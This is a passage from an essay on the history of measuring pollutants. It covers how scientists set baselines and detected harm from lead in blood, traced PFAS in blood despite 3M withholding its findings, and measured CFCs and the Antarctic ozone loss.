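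Patterson wanted scientists to stop calling the common level of lead normal. He proposed "typical" for what most people had and "natural" for what they would have had without human contamination. By his estimate, natural blood contained less than 1 microgram of lead per 100 grams. The average American had 25, and classical poisoning generally began at about 80. The average American therefore had a threefold margin of safety against classical poisoning, but also had at least 25 times the natural amount of lead. Patterson concluded that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult".

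Patterson's baseline was much better than Kehoe's, and later work suggests that his estimate was, if anything, too cautious. The Oxford Lead Symposium puts Americans' lead burdens in that period at 600 times the pre-industrial level. But a large increase is not evidence of injury, and Patterson had not tested whether people with 25 micrograms were any worse off than people with less. In April 1968 the magazine *Scientist and Citizen* devoted an issue to lead. The Lead Industries Association (1968), a trade body, called the issue "misleading and extremely objectionable" in a letter to its directors. The magazine itself said that it was not yet clear to anyone whether low-level exposure was harmful.

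### Lead in children's teeth

Researchers needed a record of each child's past exposure to lead. A blood test mostly reflects the previous month or two, so it could miss what a seven-year-old took in as a toddler, when exposure may have been highest. Baby teeth store lead for years, and children that age lose them anyway.

Mosman's *Lead and Delinquency* reports that Needleman and his colleagues collected the shed teeth of 2,146 schoolchildren. They measured the lead in the dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel, and compared the children with the highest and lowest levels. According to The Pump Handle, the high group had at least 27 parts per million and the low group had less than 5.1. The groups were similar in race, birth weight and parents' IQ.

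*Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979) compares 58 high-lead children with 100 low-lead children. The high-lead group averaged about 102 on the IQ test and the low-lead group about 106.5. The high-lead group also did worse on tests of attention and speech processing, and none of the 39 other variables the researchers examined could explain the differences. Teachers rated the children's behaviour on 11 items and gave the high-lead group markedly worse ratings on nine. Blood tests taken when some of these children were younger had averaged about 35 µg/dL, less than half of Kehoe's threshold.

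The low-lead children were not free of lead, so the gap of about 4.5 points measures the effect of having more lead rather than any. But comparing only the extremes makes a difference easier to find. Only 158 of the 2,146 children who had given teeth were in the final comparison, and if the researchers' reasons for leaving children out were related to both lead and IQ, the result could be wrong. High-lead families might also have differed from the others in some way that none of the 39 variables captured.

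Critics attacked the study on these points for years. In 1991 the psychologists Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr accused Needleman of scientific misconduct, mainly over how he had selected children and variables for analysis. A hearing board at the University of Pittsburgh found in 1992 that he had not committed misconduct. The verdict did not settle whether lead lowers IQ. Researchers still had to see whether studies of other children found the same thing.

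One of the strongest later studies followed children from early childhood and tested them at age ten. David Bellinger and colleagues found that each additional 10 µg/dL of lead in a child's blood at 24 months was associated with an IQ 5.8 points lower, after adjustment for other differences. The children averaged only 6.5 µg/dL at that age. In the 1970s, children with so little lead were too rare to study easily. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 9.9 points), and blood lead at other ages had no significant association with IQ.

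### The national survey of 1976–80

Studies of a few hundred children could link lead to injury, but they could not show how much lead people across the country carried or how much of it came from petrol. The second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey covered 27,801 people, and government scientists measured blood lead in 9,933 of them, according to LEAD Action News.

*National Estimates of Blood Lead Levels* (Mahaffey, Annest and colleagues, 1982) found that 1.9% of Americans had blood lead levels of at least 30 µg/dL, the level then considered elevated. Under the threshold of 10 µg/dL that the CDC adopted nine years later, the same samples would have put about 78% of the population in the elevated range.

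The survey also showed a fall in blood lead that its designers had not set out to find. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that the average had fallen by about 37% between February 1976 and February 1980. That was a drop of 5.4 µg/dL, which implies starting and ending levels of roughly 14.6 and 9.2. Over the same period, the amount of lead in American petrol fell by 50%, according to the Cry Wolf Project (1983).

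The researchers found no evidence that laboratory error or survey design had produced the trend. It remained after they adjusted for age, sex, race, income, region, season and how urban an area was. They also thought changes in diet or exposure to paint were unlikely to explain it. The study used the comparison over time that Geoffrey Rose recommended for exposures that everyone shares, and here the exposure had changed quickly enough to have a clear effect.

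An experiment in Turin, Italy, tested the connection more directly. Suppliers made the local petrol additive with lead from Broken Hill in Australia, which has a different mix of isotopes from most European lead. After they stopped in 1979, the Broken Hill signature in people's blood dropped by 30%, which LEAD Action News takes to mean that petrol supplied about 30% of the lead in their bodies.

The American figures suggest a larger share. Average blood lead fell by 37% as petrol lead fell by 50%, so if other sources stayed constant, petrol had supplied about three quarters of the lead in blood. Petrol's share may have differed between the two places, but each method also has a bias. The Turin experiment would miss petrol lead that reached people in food grown elsewhere, while the American estimate would include the effect of any unnoticed fall in lead from other sources. Both suggest that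 petrol was a major source, but neither establishes its exact share.

### From 60 to 3.5

The CDC's level of concern for lead in children's blood was about 60 µg/dL at the start of the 1970s. It fell to 30 later in the decade, 25 in 1985, 10 in 1991, 5 in 2012 and 3.5 in 2021. Better studies drove much of this decline, and the removal of lead from petrol made many of those studies possible. When nearly every child had more than 10 µg/dL, researchers could not compare children with 2 and children with 8. As average levels fell, they could use less exposed children as controls, and they found harm in children with as much lead as the control groups in earlier studies.

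Since 2012 the CDC has set its blood lead cut-off at a percentile of levels in the population rather than at a level that signals visible illness. This resembles Kehoe's method in deriving the cut-off from what is common in the population, but the CDC does not describe levels below it as safe.

Lower thresholds also require more accurate laboratory tests. Until 2025, federal rules allowed a laboratory to pass its proficiency tests with results up to 4 µg/dL from the correct value. At that tolerance, a child with 3 µg/dL could receive a result of 7, twice the current cut-off, or zero. The rules now allow an error of 2 µg/dL at these low levels, which is still more than half the cut-off.

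Quest Diagnostics' *Childhood blood lead levels have declined by 95%* reports that blood lead in children aged one to five averaged 15.2 µg/dL in national surveys from 1976–80 and 0.83 µg/dL in those from 2011–16. The later average is still about 50 times the lowest estimate of the pre-industrial level, 0.016 µg/dL.

The United States still tracks children's blood lead in two main ways. The national survey provides an average for the whole country but tests too few children to reveal a problem in one city. The Childhood Blood Lead Surveillance programme collects routine test results, which can reveal local problems only where doctors test enough children. WasteMINZ's *Current Position of Human Health Risks from Lead (Pb) Exposure* calls this testing inconsistent and notes that the national average hides differences between places and social groups.

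In April 2025 the federal government dismissed the staff of the CDC's childhood lead programme. Milwaukee had asked the agency for help with lead contamination in its schools, and the CDC replied that it no longer had the staff. In June the government reinstated some of the employees it had dismissed from the CDC's environmental health centre, which ran the programme.

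## Identifying an unknown substance in the blood: PFAS

Patterson knew which substance he was measuring but had to work out how much of it was natural. The natural level of PFAS in human blood is practically zero, because compounds that bind fluorine to carbon are extremely rare in nature, but the researchers who first detected one there did not know what it was. Donald Taves, a fluoride specialist at the University of Rochester, found the first clear evidence of it in 1968. 3M, which made the compound, identified it in 1975 but did not tell the public that it was in US blood banks until May 2000.

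### Two forms of fluorine

Fluorine occurs in blood in two forms. Fluoride, which towns add to drinking water to protect teeth, is a free, electrically charged atom. Organic fluorine is fluorine bound to carbon, as in PFAS. The dyes and electrodes that chemists used to measure fluoride do not respond to organic fluorine, so even a large amount of PFAS in a blood sample would not affect the reading.

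To measure organic fluorine, a chemist has to break its bonds to carbon:

1. Divide the sample in two.
2. Measure the free fluoride in one part.
3. Burn the other part to ash at about 600°C, which turns organic fluorine into fluoride, and measure the total.
4. Subtract the free fluoride from the total. The remainder is organic fluorine.

This subtraction came out of a dispute about fluoridated water. Around 1960 Wallace Armstrong and Leon Singer, at the University of Minnesota, reported that people in fluoridated and unfluoridated cities had the same amount of fluoride in their blood. Travis (2024), in *The Discovery and Analysis of PFAS (‘Forever Chemicals’) in Human Blood*, recounts that this worried Taves, who expected blood fluoride to be higher in people who swallowed more of it. In 1966 he published his own measurements, which were about a tenth of the accepted value.

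Singer and Armstrong replied that they had used two very different methods, ashing and diffusion, and that the results supported each other. In diffusion, nothing is burned. Acid turns fluoride into a gas that drifts across a sealed dish into a trap. But the results agreed for unrelated reasons. According to Taves, the diffusion results were too high because some other substance was also reaching the trap. He could find nothing wrong with the ashing results, and he got similar ones when he burned his own samples completely.

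In March 1968 Taves proposed that both sides were right because they had measured different things. He had found about 1 micromole of fluoride per litre of serum (µM), and Singer and Armstrong had found 7.5 µM. If the first figure was free fluoride and the second was the total, the remaining 6.5 µM, or 87%, was organic fluorine. Later that year he reported that 80–90% of the fluoride in his own serum appeared only after ashing. Other evidence suggested a large, stable molecule, which he thought might be a fluorocarbon. Singer eventually agreed that serum contained both forms. In *Metabolic Handling of Perfluorooctanoic Acid in Rats* (1980), he and Ophaug called their existence generally accepted and credited Taves with the observation.

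### Twenty litres of plasma

Taves gave the problem to a doctoral student, Warren Guy. With the chemist Wallace Brey, they tested plasma, the liquid part of blood, from 106 people in five American cities. The paper that Guy (1975) sent to 3M reports organic fluorine in 104 of them, and an average of 1.35 µM. The other two may well have had some too, but both had more than 7 µM of free fluoride, and a difference of about 1 µM between two readings of that size is hard to detect.

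The subtraction also solved the puzzle that had started the dispute. Average free fluoride rose from 0.38 µM in Albany, New York, where the water contained almost none, to 4.3 µM in Andrews, Texas, where it contained 5.6 parts per million. Average organic fluorine was about the same in both cities. Earlier researchers had unknowingly added the two forms together, which hid the effect of the water. Because they had not detected the pollutant, they wrongly concluded that the body keeps its fluoride level steady however much fluoride people drink.

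To identify the compound, the team needed much more of it than one donor could provide, so they pooled 20 litres of plasma and purified it in five steps. About a third of the organic fluorine ended up in one main fraction, and the final sample contained only about 60 micrograms of fluorine.

Brey analysed the sample by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). Fluorine atoms in a strong magnetic field absorb radio waves, and the exact frequency depends on which atoms surround them, so each position in a molecule gives its own peak. The peaks from the blood sample indicated a chain of carbon atoms covered in fluorine, with some other chemical group at one end. The team compared them with the peaks of PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid), an eight-carbon PFAS that 3M sold to DuPont for making Teflon:

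| Position of the fluorine | Compound from blood (ppm) | PFOA (ppm) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the chain | −81.0 | −82.6 | 1.6 |
| Next to the end | −126.0 | −127.6 | 1.6 |
| Middle of the chain | −121.5 | −124.2 | 2.7 |
| Middle of the chain | −120.3 | −123.1 | 2.8 |
| Next to the acid group | −114.3 | −120.2 | 5.9 |

The way the team calibrated the two runs could explain a difference of 2 or 3 parts per million (ppm), but not the 6 ppm difference next to the acid group. That group is where PFOA differs from PFOS (perfluorooctanesulfonic acid), which has a similar chain but an acid group containing sulphur.

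Guy mentioned a sulphur-containing acid as a possibility, but there was a more ordinary explanation for the position of that one peak. The team had purified the sample with methanol, and after they presented the work, an audience member pointed out that methanol reacts very quickly with acids like PFOA. The reaction alters the acid group, so it could have moved the peak. In 1979 Guy still thought the main compound was probably a derivative of PFOA. Comparing the spectrum with a sample of PFOS could have settled the matter, but 3M was almost certainly the only company that made PFOS.

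### The match at 3M

Before the talk, on 14 August 1975, Guy had telephoned 3M to ask whether its stain repellent, Scotchgard, contained such compounds. According to a 3M memo quoted by Travis, the staff "plead ignorance" and suggested testing blood from places such as New Guinea, where people used little Teflon cookware or Scotchgard. 3M's *Chronology*, an internal document marked confidential, records another call on 22 August, in which a 3M employee advised Guy not to speculate. Three days later, 3M sent someone to hear the talk in Chicago.

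Richard Newmark, a 3M chemist, then compared the academics' spectrum with those of the company's own products. PFOS had a peak at −114.2 ppm, almost exactly where the blood sample had the peak that could not have come from PFOA. 3M's *Organic Fluorine Compounds in Blood*, another internal chronology, dates the match to 6 November 1975. Three weeks earlier, Guy had written to the company asking for ideas on how to characterise the compound.

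On 16 December, three 3M employees visited Guy and Taves in Rochester and proposed that 3M try to isolate and identify the organic fluorine in human blood. Travis reports that the company did not tell Guy and Taves about the match it already had.

The evidence for why 3M kept quiet is weaker than the evidence that it did. According to notes in 3M's files, Newmark said that company lawyers had urged his laboratory not to release the compound's identity. ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024) reports that he told a colleague much the same in the 1990s. Both accounts depend on Newmark's memory, and when ProPublica called him, he no longer remembered anything about PFOS.

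3M also began testing its own staff. In February 1976 it developed a method for measuring organic fluorine in blood at parts per billion, and its results for American Red Cross blood agreed with published values. By October it had found 100 times the "normal" level in some laboratory staff, and up to 300 times that level in workers at one plant and 1,000 times at another. "Normal" seems to have meant the level in the general public, as it had for Kehoe.

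Starting in 1978, 3M's chemists published some of their methods, but these did little to help outsiders find PFOS. Gas chromatography, then a standard way to separate compounds, works only on substances that evaporate easily, which PFAS do not. In 1980 two 3M chemists described how to convert PFOA into a compound that evaporates easily. The conversion did not work for PFOS, so a laboratory that followed the paper could have measured PFOA in people's blood and missed the larger amount of PFOS. The notes at 3M list an internal report from about 1979 with measurements of both compounds in workers.

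The notes also contain an awkward point about the PFOA paper, which tested the method on human serum that contained no PFOA until some was added. If PFOA had been the main fluorine compound in nearly everyone's blood, as Guy and Taves believed, such serum should have been hard to find.

Measuring only total organic fluorine also left its source open to dispute. In 1981 Jon Belisle, one of the two chemists, published measurements of serum from a rural district in China where people were unlikely to have 3M products. He concluded that nearly everyone has organic fluorine in their blood and that no conclusive evidence showed industry was the main source. His method turned every fluorine compound into the same fluoride, so it could not distinguish a natural compound from Scotchgard. But his employer, 3M, had matched the compound in American blood to one of its own products six years earlier.

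### Kris Hansen's clean samples

In 1997 a laboratory working for 3M tested the blood of factory workers for PFOS, along with Red Cross blood for comparison. The Red Cross samples should have been clean, but they also appeared to contain PFOS. Jim Johnson, a senior 3M scientist, asked Kris Hansen, a chemist who had joined the company about a year earlier, to find out whether the laboratory had made a mistake. Johnson later told ProPublica that he had found PFOS in the general public's blood himself in the late 1970s, which Hansen did not know when he gave her the task.

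She found PFOS in every sample she tested, from hundreds of people and more than a dozen blood banks. Her managers suspected contamination, which was reasonable to check for, as the microplastics studies show. She cleaned the instrument and then the whole laboratory, tested her syringes, bags and tubes, and repeated the work at the factory that made the instruments, but the results did not change. A colleague gave her some vials without saying what was in them. After she reported finding PFOS, he told her the blood was his horse's, apparently to show that her method found PFOS in everything.

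To answer that objection, Hansen looked for blood that should contain no PFOS. Some samples from rural China in the 1980s and 1990s had no trace of it, and neither did blood collected before 3M created the compound. Swedish samples from 1957 and 1971 did contain it. If her laboratory had contaminated the samples, the oldest ones would have tested positive too. Stored blood gave her the uncontaminated comparison group that Kehoe had never found for lead.

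Her team also found PFOS in cows, chickens, rabbits, pigs and eagles, and lab rats that ate more fish meal tended to have more of it, which suggested that it was spreading through the food chain. In the 1970s, Guy and Taves had found no organic fluorine in the blood of 11 kinds of animal, including horses, and had taken this as a sign that people got it from consumer products. But their method could not detect less than 0.3 µM of fluorine, equivalent to about 9 nanograms of PFOS per millilitre (ng/mL), so the animals could have had smaller amounts.

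In May 1998 3M told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it had found PFOS in blood from around the country, and maintained that the compound caused "no adverse effects" at the levels in its workers. Early in 1999 Hansen presented her findings to 3M's chief executive. The company then limited her to experiments a supervisor had requested and gave the PFOS research to someone else.

Hansen had measured exposure but could not say whether it hurt anyone. 3M reasoned that if its workers were healthy, people with far less PFOS in their blood must be safe. This argument resembles Kehoe's about lead and has the same weakness. It also left out evidence the company had. ProPublica reports that 3M's own experiments in the late 1970s killed monkeys at 4.5 milligrams of PFOS per kilogram of body weight a day, and that in 1979 its executives told an outside toxicologist about liver abnormalities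 in workers. The monkeys' dose was far higher than any the public took in, so their deaths do not show that ordinary levels are harmful.

### From total fluorine to named compounds

Hansen could identify PFOS because she had an instrument that nobody had in 1975. It combines liquid chromatography, which separates dissolved compounds without evaporating them, with tandem mass spectrometry, which weighs each molecule and then weighs its fragments. To find PFOS, it works as follows:

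1. A pump pushes the extract through a packed tube. Different compounds stick to the packing to different degrees, so PFOS comes out at a known time.
2. The instrument gives the molecules an electric charge and lets through only those with a mass of 499, the mass of charged PFOS.
3. It breaks these molecules apart and counts only the fragments with a mass of 99.

Another substance would have to match PFOS in all three respects to be mistaken for it. This does happen if the analyst chooses the wrong fragment. PFOS produces a fragment with a mass of 80 that often gives a stronger signal. But in *Compound-Specific, Quantitative Characterization of Organic Fluorochemicals in Biological Matrices*, Hansen, Clemen and colleagues found that something else in the tissue of certain animals produced the same fragment, so they used another fragment whose signal was weaker but more specific.

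The new method was also very sensitive, detecting as little as 1.7 ng/mL of PFOS in half a millilitre of serum. Travis gives a detection limit of 50 parts per billion (about 50 ng/mL) for 1997. A laboratory with that limit would not have detected PFOS in the average American's blood.

The study appeared in print in 2001. In the manuscript, Hansen and colleagues report an average of 33 ng/mL of PFOS in 65 samples of human serum from American supply companies. Every sample contained both PFOS and PFOA, though much less PFOA. The team could not find any human serum clean enough to use as a blank, so they used rabbit serum. They also found PFOS and PFOA in the Teflon cap liners of some of their jars and stopped using those liners.

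Fluorine makes up 65% of the weight of PFOS, so 33 ng/mL of PFOS contains about 22 ng/mL of fluorine. Together, the four compounds the team measured contained about 31 ng/mL of fluorine. Guy's average of 1.35 µM equals about 26 ng/mL, and the team considered the two results consistent, given the uncertainty in both methods.

That agreement may be partly luck. Guy and his colleagues had tested their furnace on pure PFOA and found that it turned only 21% of the fluorine into fluoride. If the same were true of every fluorine compound in the blood, the real total in the 1970s would have been about 124 ng/mL, and the four compounds would account for only a quarter of it. Two other results suggest the error was much smaller. 3M's separate method gave similar values in 1976, and chemists who later used the new technique on blood given in and around western Maryland in 1974 found a median of 29.5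 ng/mL of PFOS, or about 19 ng/mL of fluorine. PFOS may have released more of its fluorine in the furnace than PFOA did.

Once laboratories could measure individual compounds, they could monitor the whole population. The CDC's national health survey has included PFAS since 1999–2000, according to ITRC's *Emerging Health and Environmental Concerns*, a guide from a coalition of American environmental regulators. This monitoring began 43 years after Scotchgard went on sale in 1956 and 24 years after 3M's match. The survey has found several PFAS in nearly everyone tested, at levels that have fallen as manufacturers cut production.

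Measuring PFAS in drinking water took longer. In 2009 EPA published its first validated method, which covered 14 compounds and could detect PFOS at 1.4 nanograms per litre (ng/L) and PFOA at 1.7 ng/L. If its quantitation limits are three times as high, as in the EMA's formulas, they are about 4 and 5 ng/L, close to the 2024 limit of 4 ng/L.

### What targeted tests miss

Tests that look for a fixed list of compounds cannot find a PFAS that is not on the list. To add a compound, a laboratory normally needs a pure sample of it, called a reference standard, to learn when it leaves the chromatography column and how strong a signal a given amount produces. *Addressing Urgent Questions for PFAS in the 21st Century* (Ng, Cousins and colleagues, 2021) reports that suppliers sold standards for only about 80 of the thousands of PFAS. Laboratories can search for unknown compounds without standards,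 but this requires expensive equipment and specialist staff.

Companies can also restrict access to standards. In January 2021 the supplier Wellington Laboratories told its customers that the chemical company Solvay had threatened to sue it for patent infringement. Wellington had been selling a standard for a compound that Solvay used in place of PFOA. Ng and colleagues warn that such threats could let manufacturers delay research on whether their products are spreading or toxic. Guy and Taves had a similar problem in 1975, when the only company likely to have PFOS for comparison was the one that made it.

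EPA's lists of PFAS to test for have grown but are still short. ITRC reports that the agency's national drinking water survey for 2023–25 covers 29 PFAS, and that a draft method for water, soil and other materials covers up to 40. An earlier survey tested for six and found at least one in about 4% of water supplies, while ProPublica cites an estimate that at least 45% of American tap water contains PFAS. These percentages are not directly comparable, since one is for water supplies and the other for tap water, but testing for more compounds at lower concentrations will find PFAS in more places.

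Chemists can use Taves's subtraction to check how much a targeted test has missed. They measure all the organic fluorine in a sample, then subtract the fluorine in the compounds they have identified. Suppose a blood sample contains 40 ng/mL of organic fluorine, and a targeted test finds 20 ng/mL of PFOS and 10 ng/mL of PFOA. The PFOS contains 13 ng/mL of fluorine and the PFOA about 7, which leaves 20 ng/mL, or half the total, unexplained.

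The unexplained half may not be PFAS, because some medicines, anaesthetics and insecticides also contain organic fluorine. Its size is also less certain than either measurement, because it includes the errors of both. Hansen and colleagues considered their results accurate to within 30%. Even if the total in the example were exact, an error of that size in the identified fluorine would mean that the identified and unexplained amounts could each be anywhere from 14 to 26 ng/mL.

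Hansen and colleagues recommended measuring total organic fluorine alongside the named compounds, because they could not tell how much of the total their four compounds represented. This question has become more important as manufacturers have replaced older compounds. In 2002, 3M announced that it would replace PFOS with PFBS, a related compound that also persists in the environment. Ng and colleagues write that researchers are increasingly finding substitutes in people and wildlife. PFOS and PFOA levels have fallen in the national survey, but this does not establish that people now have less PFAS in their blood overall. To find out, the CDC would have to measure total organic fluorine in stored samples from each round of the survey and compare it with the sum of the compounds it already measures.

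## Measuring a slow change in the whole atmosphere: ozone

Lead and PFAS remain in the bodies of people they may harm, so researchers could look for both in blood. CFCs damage the ozone layer, many kilometres overhead. Detecting that damage took two instruments, one to measure CFCs in the air and one to measure ozone. Their inventors built them about thirty years apart, and neither was trying to study CFCs.

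### Lovelock's electron capture detector

The British scientist James Lovelock dates his invention of the electron capture detector to 1956, in *Significant scientific contributions by James Lovelock*. It grew out of a fault. The chemist Andrea Sella recounts that certain solvents, especially carbon tetrachloride, inexplicably killed the current in an earlier detector. Lovelock found that their molecules were capturing the electrons that carried it, and he turned this into a way of measuring them:

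1. A gas chromatograph separates an air sample into its component gases, which come out one after another.
2. Each gas passes through a small chamber, where a radioactive source knocks electrons loose from nitrogen. A voltage draws the electrons to an electrode, producing a steady current.
3. When a gas that captures electrons comes through, the current drops. The size of the drop shows how much of the gas there was.

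LCGC North America's *Selectivity and Sensitivity* (2022) explains that elements towards the upper right of the periodic table attract electrons most strongly. These include chlorine and fluorine, which make up most of a CFC molecule. Hydrocarbons contain only carbon and hydrogen and give little or no signal, so methane does not mask the CFCs even though the air contains much more of it.

For these gases, the new detector was about a thousand times as sensitive as Lovelock's previous one. IUPAC's *electron capture detector* gives a detection limit of about one part per trillion for the substances the device detects best. The detector works only at low concentrations, because once a gas has captured nearly all the electrons, adding more gas barely lowers the current.

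Lovelock first measured CFCs to find out whether summer haze over southern England came from industry. CFCs have no known natural source, so he could use them to identify air that had passed over cities. But he also found them on the west coast of Ireland, in clean wind off the Atlantic. In 1971–72 he took his home-made equipment on the research ship *Shackleton* from Britain to Antarctica, although a research council had refused him a grant. He found CFC-11, one of the two most common CFCs, in every air sample. It averaged about 70 parts per trillion in the northern hemisphere and less in the southern, as expected of a gas released mainly by northern industry.

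The natural level of CFC-11 was zero, so Lovelock did not have to reconstruct a baseline as Clair Patterson had for lead. But he had no evidence that it caused harm. Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* quotes his 1973 paper as saying that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard". That was a reasonable view of a trace of unreactive gas in the air people breathe. But because the gases reacted with almost nothing near the ground, they survived long enough to reach the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the ozone.

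### A prediction from chemistry

In 1971 Lovelock compared figures with Ray McCarthy, who ran the CFC laboratory at DuPont, the largest producer. Lovelock's estimate of how much of the gas was in the air nearly matched McCarthy's estimate of how much had ever escaped, so almost none had broken down. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about this at a scientific meeting. In 1973 he and Mario Molina set out to learn what would eventually destroy the gas.

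In his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995), Rowland lists the three ways gases are usually removed from the lower atmosphere. Visible sunlight splits coloured molecules, rain carries away those that dissolve, and oxygen compounds react with almost any molecule that has a carbon-hydrogen bond. None of these works on CFC-11, which is colourless, barely dissolves and contains no hydrogen. It stays in the atmosphere until it drifts up to 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone, where more energetic ultraviolet light breaks it apart. Molina and Rowland calculated that an average molecule would last roughly 40 to 75 years.

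The light frees a chlorine atom, which then attacks ozone (O₃):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged and can destroy more ozone. At first Molina and Rowland thought the loss of ozone would be negligible, since so little CFC reached the stratosphere. Then they calculated that one chlorine atom could destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it left the stratosphere. Industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year. They published in June 1974, when nobody had observed any loss of ozone.

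Researchers could test part of the prediction straight away. If sunlight was destroying CFCs in the stratosphere, their concentration should fall with height. Lovelock flew on a Royal Air Force transport plane in 1974 and found the expected drop about 8 kilometres up. In 1975, two groups ran a more demanding test by sending balloons much higher to collect air. Their CFC-11 readings closely matched the profile Molina and Rowland had calculated. The measurements confirmed where CFCs broke down but did not show that ozone was falling.

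Something in the lower atmosphere might also have been removing CFCs unnoticed, in which case fewer would reach the ozone. To rule that out, researchers compared the total amount released with the total still in the air. They relied on measurements from remote sites, because city air has high concentrations and makes up a tiny part of the atmosphere. Winds mix the two hemispheres in about 15 months, so CFC-11 levels differed by only about 10% from north to south, even though the north released about 95% of the gas. A few well-placed stations could therefore represent the whole atmosphere, whereas the blood-lead survey had needed nearly 10,000 people to represent one country.

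CFC-11 in the northern hemisphere rose from about 70 parts per trillion in 1971 to 170 in 1979 and 250 in 1987. By 1995, researchers had estimated its atmospheric lifetime at 50 years, within the range calculated two decades earlier, so an undiscovered process was unlikely to be removing much of it.

### The ozone record at Halley

In the 1920s, the British physicist Gordon Dobson designed a ground-based spectrophotometer that compares two ultraviolet wavelengths in sunlight, for example 311.45 and 332.4 nanometres. Ozone absorbs a fair amount of the shorter wavelength and almost none of the longer one, so the ratio of their intensities shows how much ozone the light has passed through. As with Patterson's isotope dilution, using a ratio cancels out many disturbances, such as thin cloud, which dims both wavelengths by about the same proportion.

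One Dobson unit (DU) is the amount of ozone that would form a layer a hundredth of a millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure. The world average is about 300 DU, or 3 millimetres. If 300 DU cut the shorter wavelength to 50% of its original strength relative to the longer one, 200 DU would cut it to 63%. The operator also has to allow for the height of the sun, because slanting light passes through more ozone.

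British scientists began measuring ozone at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, in 1956. Dobson expected a peak in early spring like the one at Spitsbergen in the Arctic, but the Halley readings stayed at about 300 DU through the winter and rose only in November. He realised that a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, kept ozone-rich air out until it broke up in late spring. Spring ozone was therefore naturally lower in Antarctica than in the Arctic. Someone who had started measuring there in 1980 could easily have assumed that a reading of 230 DU was natural too.

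By then few researchers expected to see much change anywhere. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that models predicted a global loss of about 1% (3 DU) a decade, clearest at an altitude of about 40 kilometres. Ozone varies naturally by far more than that, and few instruments could hold their calibration to 1% for ten years. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) notes that the models described the atmosphere at 30° north, and that people often accepted the results as global by default.

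Jonathan Shanklin joined the British Antarctic Survey in 1977, where his tasks included checking a large backlog of handwritten readings from Halley. *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by the UK research funding agency UKRI, describes how he compared recent and older values for an open day. He meant to reassure visitors that spray cans and Concorde's exhaust had done no harm, but he found less ozone in recent springs than in earlier ones. When he worked through the remaining years to see whether this was a one-off, he found a steady decline since the late 1970s. The October average had been 300 to 320 Dobson units in the 1960s, and in 1984 it was below 200.

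The loss was found late partly because nobody plotted the numbers until the instrument had been recording it for several years.

In a paper published in May 1985, Farman and colleagues argued that the winds had apparently not changed, and that extreme cold might make the Antarctic stratosphere uniquely sensitive to chlorine. They also plotted the ozone readings with measurements of CFCs in southern air, which had risen as the ozone fell. The match was striking, but anything else that had grown steadily since the 1960s would have matched too.

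### The readings NASA flagged

Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team, corrected the popular story that the agency's satellite saw the ozone hole years earlier but its software threw the low readings away. In a letter printed in IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), he traced the story to a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview.

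NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had carried an ozone mapper since 1978. Its software kept odd readings but flagged anything below 180 DU as a possible error, because nobody had ever reported a reliable value that low. Such readings also called for caution because of how the program calculated ozone. It converted reflected ultraviolet light into an amount of ozone using typical patterns of ozone at different heights, and its 21 standard patterns covered totals from 200 to 650 DU. Scientists had built those patterns from past observations, so the program was least reliable in conditions nobody had observed before.

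Processing ran about nine months behind, so the team did not reach the October 1983 data until mid-1984 (members' recollections vary between June, July and August). They noticed a sudden jump in flags over Antarctica and ruled out a fault in the satellite. The only Antarctic ground data they had to check against came from the South Pole, where the Dobson instrument had given about 300 DU. Those readings were wrong because the operator had measured on the wrong wavelengths. The Halley readings would have supported the satellite data, but the British did not send them to the international archive.

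In October 1984 the South Pole station sent NASA new data, which agreed with the satellite's measurements. That December the team submitted a summary of its findings for a conference in Prague the following August, and the British paper came out in between.

Farman gave a less kind account in an oral-history interview, quoted in the comments on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. He said that NASA had flagged about 70% of that October's data and "no-one was looking at it". The conference summary is good evidence that somebody was looking at it, at least by late 1984. But he was right that the screening caused delays, as did poor communication. In October 1983 Shanklin had written to NASA's Wallops Island centre to ask whether satellites could confirm readings of around 200 DU at Halley. Wallops worked with balloons and rockets, while another centre ran the satellite instruments. In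 any case, nobody would process the relevant data for another eight months.

Shigeru Chubachi had reported low ozone before either group. He measured it at Japan's Syowa station from February 1982 to January 1983 and presented the results at a conference in Greece in 1984. According to a comment by Martin Heimann on RealClimate, people at the conference told Chubachi to go back and check his calibration. The British had almost three decades of readings from one place, but Chubachi's report covered a single year and offered no explanation, so readers could not easily tell a real loss from a bad instrument.

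A disagreement between two instruments can reveal an error, but it takes other evidence to show which instrument is wrong. NASA had one satellite and one ground station, and it had learned to trust the ground station. A third set of readings would probably have settled the question in days.

Readings from other stations did settle an earlier dispute about whether the ozone hole existed before CFCs could have caused it. In 1958 scientists at the French station Dumont d'Urville used photographic plates to measure ozone and reported 110 to 120 DU, as low as in a modern ozone hole. Some people have taken this as evidence that the hole came first, but NOAA, the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, points out that Dobson instruments at several other Antarctic stations found no such low values that year.

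These comparisons also show how small a change the instruments can detect together. NOAA's *Antarctic Ozone Changes*, a chapter from a later ozone assessment, allows for a difference of 10 to 15 DU between the satellite and the Dobson network. That difference would hide the predicted change of 3 DU a decade, but not a loss of more than 100 DU.

Satellite measurements later revealed a fault in the balloon instruments. *A Post-2013 Drop-off in Total Ozone at a Third of Global Ozonesonde* reports that readings at 14 of 37 stations suddenly dropped by 3–7% relative to satellite and ground measurements between 2014 and 2016. Changes to the balloon hardware were probably a major cause. Anyone with only the balloon data could have mistaken the drop for several decades of ozone loss at the rate the old models predicted.

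### The flights of 1987

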